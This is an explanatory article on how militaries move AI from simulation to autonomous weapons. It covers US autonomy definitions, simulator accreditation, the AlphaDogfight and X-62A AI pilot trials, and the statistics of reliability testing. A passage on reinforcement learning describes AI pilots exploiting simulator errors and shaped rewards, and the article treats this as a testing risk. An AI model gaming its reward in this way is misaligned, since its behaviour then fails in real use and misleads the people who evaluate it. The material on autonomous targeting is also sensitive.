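# The staged adoption of military AI, from simulation to autonomous weapons

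## The stages and the terms used to describe them

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a person's eyes or judgment, such as spotting a truck in hours of drone video, flying an aircraft, or deciding which incoming missile to shoot at first. This software can fail in ways its builders did not foresee, and in a weapon a failure can kill the wrong people. Armed forces therefore say they adopt it in steps, giving a system riskier work only after it has done well at something safer.

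The process comes down to five stages:

1. Simulation. The software runs inside a computer model of the world, where a mistake costs nothing.
2. Testing on real equipment. The software runs on an actual drone, vehicle or ship, usually on a closed range.
3. Unarmed use. Military units rely on the system in their daily work, but it neither carries a weapon nor recommends a target. Supply, maintenance and surveillance are the usual jobs.
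4. Advice or fire under supervision. The system proposes targets for a person to accept or reject (known as decision support), or attacks targets that a person has picked, or picks its own while a person watches and can stop it.
5. Autonomous operation. The system selects and attacks targets, and nobody has to approve or watch each attack.

### Where the sequence comes from

This list is a model assembled from practice, and the main US policy documents do not prescribe it as a whole. The closest thing to a rulebook is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025). It requires technical testing and testing in realistic conditions for any weapon with autonomous functions. With some exceptions, weapons that pick their own targets also need approval from senior officials before formal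 development and again before fielding.

So testing has to come before use, but the rest of the sequence is optional. The directive does not require a service to begin in simulation, which it mentions only as a tool for rechecking software after later changes. A weapon also doesn't have to serve unarmed first, or spend any time under supervision before it operates alone. On paper, a weapon with the required signatures could go straight from the test range to stage five.

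The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, comes closer to describing a progression. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reporters read it, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from current systems, in which a human initiates each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may force the US military to adopt "completely autonomous systems". This roughly matches the move from stage four to stage five, but it appears in a chapter about the future, and Bloomberg's account mentions no test or approval that would mark the change. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously at present.

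The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, orders faster adoption of AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It also orders rigorous testing, but sets out no stages that connect testing to adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The definitions below come from the directive's January 2023 text, and the update may have changed them.

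### Three categories of weapon

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

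Many people use a different vocabulary for this, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches those phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively. The match is handy but obscures that the Pentagon defines a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon. Stage four of the sequence therefore doesn't fit within one official category, because it includes both semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous ones.

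The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator", which the 2023 version shortened to "operator". The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text still defines an operator as a person, so the deletion did not allow software to supervise other software.

The term "specific target group" is harder to define. The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the coming update, criticizes these examples for only suggesting that a target like "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. But the directive explicitly rules out a general class or a specific type of target, so an operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a specific target group.

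The commentary's example of a drone swarm is more convincing. A brigade sends the swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt the individual tanks. The operator selected the formation, but the swarm would have to work out for itself which tanks had been part of it.

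### The same hardware in different categories

Because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes the word "intended", a weapon that can choose its own targets still counts as semi-autonomous if its users do not mean it to work that way.

A change of procedure can move the same machine from one category to another, as the Altius 600 and 700 drones from the US company Anduril show. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", which would make them supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each attack, which would make them semi-autonomous. A company's marketing and an executive's interview are weak evidence of what soldiers do with the drones.

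The commentary's other example is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing the radio link, but human pilots mostly flew them until the final dive. In this case, the weapon could do more on its own than it was usually used to do. Using that capability would not have changed its category, however, because an operator chose the target either way, and the Pentagon allows semi-autonomous weapons to home in on a chosen target.

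Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on. Under the directive, the Pentagon counts them as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. If a crew fired the same missile towards a stretch of sea where nobody had picked out a ship, the missile would select its own target, with no change to its hardware or software.

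An outsider therefore can't tell a weapon's category by inspecting it, and new orders or a changed software setting alone can move it from stage four to stage five. The Pentagon partly addresses this by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding who must approve it.

### The steps of an attack

An attack is a series of steps that soldiers often call the kill chain: find something, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. A machine can do some of these steps while people do the others.

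A standard way to describe such a division of labour comes from outside weapons policy. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The table roughly matches the steps of an attack to these functions and shows what the Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon do at each step.

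| Step | Function | In a semi-autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Acquiring information | The machine may do it |
| Identify | Analysing information | The machine may do it |
| Track | Acquiring and analysing information | The machine may do it |
| Decide | Choosing an action | An operator must select the target; the machine may rank selected targets and time the shot |
| Strike | Carrying out the action | The machine may guide the weapon to the target |
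| Assess | Acquiring and analysing information | The directive does not list this step |

A "semi-autonomous" weapon can thus automate nearly everything. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, came close to this. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the radio signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact without a command.

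Parasuraman and his co-authors also used a ten-level scale for how much of a decision the machine takes. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has only a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Semi-autonomous weapons sit at about level 5 or below, and supervised ones near level 6. The scale shows how much of the choice the person makes, which the US categories leave vague. Under those categories, an operator who studies a video for ten minutes and one who clicks "accept" on a computer's suggestion have both selected a target.

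Much of the automation now happens before anyone launches a weapon, in software that gathers sensor data and suggests targets. The directive covers only weapon systems, so stand-alone software of this kind appears to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software should itself count as a weapon system because it can select targets and decide when to strike. If it did, the rules that now apply to drones and missiles would also cover some of the advisory software in stage four.

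### One image recogniser, five stages

The testing terms are easier to follow with an example, such as an imaginary program that labels each vehicle in aerial pictures as a tank or something else. Its written specification requires it to correctly label at least 90% of tanks and to mislabel no more than 5% of other vehicles as tanks.

In simulation, the developers show the program computer-generated scenes containing 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles. It correctly flags 450 of the tanks and wrongly flags 25 of the other vehicles, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. Checking these results against the specification is called verification, and the program passes.

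Validation tests whether the program is good enough for its real purpose. Suppose the purpose is to watch a road where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are tanks. With the same error rates, the program catches 18 tanks and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 vehicles. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, about 27%, are correct. This share is lower than in the test because tanks are rarer on the road, although the program still meets its specification.

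The simulation needs validating too, because simulated tanks may be easier to recognise than real ones. The developers can check this by comparing the program's results on simulated scenes with its results on photographs of similar scenes. In the next step, called accreditation, an official decides whether the simulation can be used as evidence for a stated purpose. The official might accept it for open desert in daylight but not for snow.

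At stage two, the recogniser goes onto a real drone. In developmental testing, engineers fly it over parked vehicles at different heights, in dust and in poor light, to find faults and measure performance. In operational testing, typical users try to do their jobs with it in realistic conditions, ideally while an opposing team hides its tanks and puts out decoys. The Department of Defense requires confidence that its weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which tests on parked vehicles can't provide. Operational testing can also reveal problems that have little to do with the recogniser, such as a screen that nobody can read in sunlight.

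At stage three, a unit uses the recogniser to count traffic. The 49 false alarms waste an analyst's time and do no other harm. The unit gains a record of how the program behaves outside a test, but the record is of little use unless somebody checks the labels. A month on a road without tanks also provides very little evidence of how well the program finds them.

Unarmed use is different from the use of "non-lethal weapons", which are built to incapacitate. The directive does not apply to a drone that only carries a camera, which is unarmed, but it does apply to a robot that fires rubber bullets, because it covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It also covers force that involves no projectile or blast, such as jamming a radar, but an autonomous weapon that uses only this kind of non-lethal force, and only against equipment, is exempt from the senior review.

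At stage four, the recogniser's alarms appear on a screen as proposed targets. The earlier validation is no longer enough for this new purpose, because counting traffic at stage three could not show how many false alarms an operator would accept. The testers now have to measure the program and its operator together. If the operator rejects 45 of the 49 false alarms and keeps all 18 tanks, the target list still contains four vehicles that are not tanks. If the operator is tired or trusts the machine too much, the list could contain all 49 false alarms.

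At stage five, an alarm can set off an attack. Unless another safeguard prevents it, the error rate that wasted an analyst's time on the road now puts 49 wrong vehicles at risk for every 18 tanks. Retraining the recogniser on better pictures could reduce the errors, but it would also change the system. Under the directive, changes after the first round of operational testing require fresh verification, validation and testing to make sure that they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon also requires proof, before fielding, that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. These two requirements are in tension because each quick fix creates new software to test.

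## Testing in simulation, and the move to real aircraft

Armed forces use simulators to train software and to judge how well a finished weapon works. A crude simulator can be good enough for training if somebody tests the trained software elsewhere. But when officials use a simulator to decide whether to buy or field a weapon, errors in the simulator can affect their decision.

### How a simulation becomes evidence

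The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also known as Instruction 5000.61, sets the current rules for any simulation that supports a Pentagon decision. Engineers must verify and validate the simulation throughout its life, and an official must accredit it for a "specific intended use".

People who want to use the simulator must state what kind of decision it will inform, how they will run it (for example, with a person at the controls or as thousands of randomised runs) and what kind of results it will produce.

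Suppose a flight simulator gets the direction of an aircraft's nose wrong by one degree. The error hardly matters for estimating fuel consumption, but in a gunfight at a distance of 3,000 feet it puts the shot about 52 feet off, slightly more than the length of an F-16. An official could reasonably accredit this simulator for fuel estimates and reject it for gunnery.

Validating a simulation means comparing it with something real, known in the rules as a "referent". For an aircraft, the obvious referent is flight data. Engineers fly a turn, run the same turn in the simulator, and work out whether the difference matters for the intended use. Simulations of enemy weapons are harder to validate because the Pentagon may have none to measure and must rely on intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether simulated foreign forces are realistic enough, while each US service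 has the final say on its own forces in widely shared simulations.

The paperwork has to identify the exact version of the simulation, its data sources, assumptions and limitations, the criteria it had to meet, and the person or office that accepted it. But the instruction sets no maximum error, and it treats "uncertainty quantification" (estimating how far off the results could be) as a supplementary method. An official could therefore accredit a simulator that predicts a 12-second turn without knowing whether the real turn might take 11 or 14, although the record would have to describe the known limitations and risks.

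Simulations that support operational testing face additional rules, which the Pentagon updated in December 2024 with *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). Under older guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, the agency that runs the test must assess the simulator itself, and DOT&E must agree to the accreditation plan before anyone carries it out. This prevents a developer from vouching for the simulator used to test its own product.

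### How a simulator held up the F-35

The F-35 is a good example of what happens when a major weapon can't finish testing without a simulator. Because it is a crewed fighter, though, its tests provide no direct evidence about AI.

The F-35's operational tests had to include missions against modern enemy systems that the US doesn't have on its open-air test ranges. The Pentagon planned to fly these missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. The Navy began developing the simulator in 2016 (Naval Aviation News, 2023). It depends on a program called "F-35 in a Box", which replicates the exact software of the aircraft's radar and other systems (Aviation Week, *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*).

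The plan called for 64 simulated missions. They were due to finish in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*. Testers completed the last open-air trial in June 2021 and then waited more than two years for the simulator. Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic, and Aviation Week also cited disputes over intellectual property and software licences.

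The simulator still had faults when the programme's executive committee accredited it, "with limitations", on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the office's annual report on the aircraft, counts 65 deficiencies against the simulator's requirements. They affected the model of the F-35, the simulated battlespace and the models of friendly and enemy weapons. DOT&E reviewed the measures to compensate for them and decided that testing would be adequate. The test team then ran all 64 missions within the month:

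- 31 that combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences
- 22 against cruise missiles
- 11 in defence against enemy aircraft

Accrediting a simulator with known faults can be reasonable, because some faults don't affect every test. A badly modelled ground radar, for example, might not matter in a mission against cruise missiles. But the public report describes the affected areas without listing the individual faults, so outsiders can't tell how much the faults could have changed the results. The simulated enemy systems were also the hardest part to validate, because testers couldn't fly against the real ones on a range, which was why they used the simulator.

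The last test mission took place on 21 September 2023, three years late. By then, factories had produced over 900 F-35s, according to Breaking Defense. The missing trials had blocked the formal decision to start full-rate production, but low-rate production continued throughout. DOT&E published its combined test report in February 2024, too late to affect the design of aircraft already in service.

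The Navy's TOPGUN school now also uses the simulator for training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* describes a plan to expand from the single site in Maryland to five larger "super sites". Under Instruction 5000.61, training pilots is a different intended use, so the accreditation for the 64 missions doesn't automatically cover it.

### How an AI pilot learns

Developers of AI pilots often use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The program receives numbers that describe the situation, such as its own speed and the opponent's position, and responds by moving the controls. The simulator calculates what happens next and gives the program a score, called a reward. At first the program acts more or less at random. Training then makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. The result is a "policy", a rule that turns each situation into an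 action.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in the trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, finished in 2020. The program adjusted the controls of a simulated F-16 fifty times a second in one-on-one fights at close range.

The contest's guns fired no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from the aircraft's nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

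D = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

An untrained program that flies at random almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it receives almost no rewards to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, a technique called reward shaping. For instance, they rewarded the program for getting behind the opponent and penalised it for flying too low.

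They used this method to train three policies. One tried to reach a safe position behind the opponent. The other two, called "shooters", earned rewards for pointing at the opponent whichever way it faced. They learned to attack from every side, including head-on. A fourth policy chose among them ten times a second.

The training algorithm maximised the total of r + αH over a fight, where r is the reward at each moment, H measures how varied the program's choices are, and α sets how much that variety counts. The bonus for variety stops the program from settling on the first tactic that works. Training one of the three basic policies took up to a month.

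The contest's organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also trained AI opponents for the teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how each new version fought a collection of earlier versions. Once it won often enough, a copy joined the collection, and the next version had to beat that copy too. The organisers preferred to make the task gradually harder instead of relying on reward shaping, because shaped rewards can encourage unintended behaviour.

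### Why training exploits a simulator's mistakes

The same problem applies to the simulator. Training reinforces any behavior that earns a reward in simulation, whether that behavior is good flying or exploits a mistake in the simulated physics.

A simulator might slightly underestimate how much speed an aircraft loses in a hard turn. A human pilot would fly in the usual way and might not notice. An AI pilot trained there would probably turn hard far too often, because hard turns lose too little speed in the simulator. In a real aircraft it would run out of speed in the middle of the fight. A simulator can thus be accurate on average and still produce a bad pilot, because training pushes the program towards the situations where the simulator's error helps it most.

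A simulator that works well for human pilots may be unsuitable for AI pilots, because AI pilots can get into situations that no human pilot encountered during validation. Instruction 5000.61 doesn't mention AI, so the people who write the statement of intended use have to spot this problem themselves.

Some errors come from the computer hardware rather than the simulated physics. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, with the same inputs, gave slightly different outputs on different types of graphics chip. The network made 50 decisions a second, so differences of about one part in a million built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected but didn't confirm that the chips rounded numbers differently. They fixed the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two during training. Without this fix, tests on one computer would have been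 poor evidence of how the program behaved on another.

### The AlphaDogfight result

Eight teams reached the AlphaDogfight Trials, and the final took place online in August 2020. Heron Systems, which was not one of the Pentagon's usual contractors, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its AI then fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual reality headset.

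The AI won 5–0, winning most of the fights as the two aircraft first met. Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight by manoeuvring aggressively.

This was strong evidence that an AI could master the simulated game. Lockheed's losing program had also beaten a graduate of the same course 5–0 in other matches, so the result didn't depend on one lucky design. These results were much weaker evidence about real combat, even leaving aside the small number of fights.

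The biggest problem was that the simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the noise of a real sensor. DeMay and colleagues listed this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of their own contest. A real fighter pilot has to work out where the opponent is from radar, cameras and eyesight, while the opponent tries to make that difficult.

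Heron's tactics probably benefited from this. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered its own team, pointed out that Heron won by facing its opponents and shooting, a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots don't typically use. When the program knows exactly where the target is, and the gun scores a hit whenever the nose points within one degree of it, the shot becomes a problem of precise steering, which software is very good at. GTRI also noted that pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, so Banger may have been at a disadvantage. The organisers had tried to give him the same information as the AI, but he still had to read it from a display.

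### The X-62A flights

The trials led into a larger DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, or ACE. The plan was to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft, but ACE skipped the drones. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme's manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who estimated that this saved a year or more.

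The shortcut was possible because of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. It carried a safety pilot who could take over from the AI, which replaced the protection a small drone would have given by flying with nobody on board. That substitute was reasonable for a test flight, but it wouldn't be for an aircraft that flies without a crew.

AI programs from four organisations first flew the X-62A in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Engineers could switch the aircraft from one AI to another in minutes, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Pilots sometimes completed tests for two research programmes within hours of each other.

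The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time, an average of about 4,800 per flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes almost daily reprogramming. The flights showed that the team could change the software quickly and still fly safely, but they provided much less evidence that any particular version was reliable, because no version stayed the same for long.

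In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A fought a real F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose fights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* gives the closest distance between the aircraft as 2,000 feet. Defense One (2024) reported that two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout.

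In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Hefron says that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation and that the safety pilots never had to take control from it during the flights leading up to the dogfights. He declined to reveal who won the real dogfights because the outcome is classified, so the public still can't tell how much of the AI's advantage carried over from the simulator. He told Defense One that the purpose was to show a way to test AI safely in air combat, and the flights achieved that narrower goal.

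### What carried over into flight

Programs that had learned to fly in a simulator could also control a real fighter through demanding manoeuvres, which was far from certain beforehand.

Before the AI flew, the engineers mostly had to add structural limits to keep it from damaging the aircraft. The early simulations had no rules about "how not to break the airplane", in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine. Turning too hard can damage a real F-16, but it damages a simulated one only if somebody programs that in.

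Other problems appeared only in the air. Shield AI, one of the developers, recounts in *Autonomy for the World* that test pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb limiting how fast it could approach at a given distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI sells this software, so its claim of immediate improvement deserves some suspicion. Its admission that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one" is more credible because it doesn't help sales.

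A later project, Have Remy, tried to narrow the gap by changing the simulator as well as the AI. Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a missile-evading AI on the X-62A. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, the engineers trained it in an F-16 simulator adjusted to match the X-62A's aerodynamics and controls. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed's claim that engineers could feed lessons from a flight back into the software and test an update within hours.

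This approach is sensible, but the better a simulator matches one particular aircraft, the less its results prove about a different one. An update that takes only hours also leaves little time to check whether fixing one behaviour has damaged another. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a separate project flew automatic safety limits on the X-62A in September 2024. Such limits could catch some of these mistakes in the air.

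The problem of perfect information lasted much longer. An Air Force test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the X-62A as the state of the art but notes that it had no real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested environments. Nearly five years after AlphaDogfight, the AI pilots had flown a real aircraft but had not shown that they could find and follow an enemy trying to hide.

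The Air Force has started to address this. In December 2025 the maker of the PhantomStrike radar announced a contract to fit one to the X-62A. In another project, VENOM, the Air Force plans to use F-16s in their normal operational configuration as test beds. These aircraft should be a harder test than the X-62A because they are closer to what squadrons fly. They would also show whether an AI that worked on a specially adapted research jet also works with ordinary equipment.

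### Drone wingmen

The Air Force wants to use this kind of software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take on some of their riskier work. General Atomics built one prototype, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril built another, the YFQ-44A. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* dates the YFQ-42A's first flight to August 2025 and the YFQ-44A's to October 2025. Neither has a cockpit, so neither can carry a safety pilot like the one who made the X-62A tests acceptable.

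In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put government-owned autonomy software into both prototypes. It used a common architecture that should let it move programs between aircraft without depending on a single supplier. The Air Force called the installation proof that software could move across vendors and platforms.

That is useful for competition, but test results from one drone may not apply to the other, because the two come from different manufacturers and won't handle identically. A policy that learned to fly one may have learned behavior that doesn't suit the other, just as the AlphaDogfight programs learned behavior that suited their simulator. Testers would need to validate the simulator against flight data for each aircraft, then check the software on both.

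The Air Force approved both drones for production in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, and dropped the "Y" that marks a prototype from their names. One had first flown ten months earlier and the other eight months earlier. The Air Force had not yet chosen the software. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), six companies won places in a pool of possible software suppliers, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) began the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to name one primary supplier by summer 2027.

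The Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose the software that will fly their missions. The case for ordering the aircraft first is that airframes take a long time to build, software changes quickly, and early aircraft give the competing companies something real to test on. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company delivers a useful combat capability, which gives it some protection against software that performs well only in demonstrations.

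The F-35, however, shows the risk of starting production before testing is complete, as the Air Force is doing with the drones. By the time the F-35's simulated trials ended, their results could no longer affect the decision to build the first 900 aircraft. In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 drones by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the Air Force planned to buy at least 500 by 2032. If the software competition reveals a serious weakness, the Air Force will have to fix it while the drones are already in production.

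The Air Force describes the drones as "semi-autonomous". Under the Pentagon's weapons directive, that word would mean an operator selects the targets, but when applied to an aircraft it may only mean that the drone can fly parts of a mission by itself. A successful flight test can't settle which meaning applies, because keeping formation, avoiding a collision and returning to base don't depend on who decides when the drone fires.

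## How much a test can prove

Most of the evidence for moving a system to the next stage is a record of successful trials. Statisticians can calculate how much such a record proves, as long as the trials resemble real use.

### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and no trial affects any other. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask for enough trials that a system with failure rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all:

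(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,740 trials in total, because they have to add the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the probability of none. Here n is the number of trials and p is the failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

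| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good systems can also fail the test. One that fails an average of once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

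### How many live trials a programme gets

Weapons programmes can rarely run anywhere near this many tests. DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* covers a Navy missile that homes in on air-defence radars. The Navy test-fired three in the 2025 fiscal year, and one test succeeded. The programme had attempted only four such tests in all, and DOT&E called the data insufficient for even a preliminary assessment. The Navy still planned to declare the missile ready for initial use in the last three months of 2026, before formal operational testing begins. The Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile completed its first successful end-to-end flight test in December 2024, according to DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, and the Army intends to field two more batteries by fiscal year 2028.

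Even a good test record can leave a lot of uncertainty. The JASSM cruise missile succeeded in 15 of 16 test shots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official*, and Defense Daily reported the manufacturer's figure of 20 successes in 21 flights for a longer-range version. At 95% confidence, the first result rules out only failure rates above about 26%, and the second only those above about 21%. Such a record may be acceptable for a cruise missile, because a commander can fire another if the first fails, but it would be a terrible basis for trusting a weapon not to attack a bus.

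None of these results measure AI. Developers can also test an image recogniser on thousands of pictures without firing anything, so the 2,995 trials are practical for that part of a weapon. They still test the whole weapon, including its sensor, software and guidance, with only a handful of live shots.

### Software that must almost never fail

For some software, even 29,956 trials would be far too few. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as those that control aircraft. The strictest requirements allowed about one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that met this standard would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114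 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

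The second shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. In theory, this makes failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently. But when other researchers tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up on proving reliability by experiment.

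Their argument is convincing for failure rates of one in a billion, but testing can still be useful for a requirement of 1 in 1,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a similar argument they had published in 1993. They complained that others had credited them with fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, when the real limit depends on the system and the money available for testing. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt in such tests is whether the simulated set-up and the program that marks the answers are correct.

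### Using evidence from before the test

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers usually know something before they start. Bayesian statistics begins with a "prior", a description of how likely different failure rates seem before the test, and updates it with each result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a cautious version to self-driving cars. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

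The same method would work for an image recogniser that must fail less than once in 1,000 trials. Suppose the engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in the recogniser's favour then start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. They therefore reach 19 to 1 after about 830 failure-free trials instead of 2,995.

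But if the engineers are only 10% sure at the start, the same method requires about 5,710 trials. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated how many miles self-driving cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The answer was 69 million with a strong prior, 275 million with the classical formula and 476 million with a weak prior.

The savings therefore depend on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Engineers can't yet prove a neural network correct that way, so the Bayesian reply is least helpful for an AI weapon's recogniser, where it is most needed.

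Even with a strong prior, no amount of testing in the cautious method can support a claim better than the design goal in that prior, which is 1 in 10,000 in the example above. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that with some priors, a single failure makes the required claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor can become less confident as successes accumulate if the evidence before the test is weak and trials may influence each other.

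### When real targets are rare

The tank recogniser in the earlier example produced mostly false alarms because few vehicles on the road were tanks. The problem gets worse as targets become rarer. A surveillance drone might pass over 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. If its recogniser detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of everything else, it finds 95 targets and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900 objects, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

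The recogniser labels 99.0% of all objects correctly, which sounds excellent. But a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the recogniser on about 3,150 ordinary objects without a false alarm. They would also have to check that it still detected enough real targets, since a program can reduce false alarms by raising fewer alarms overall.

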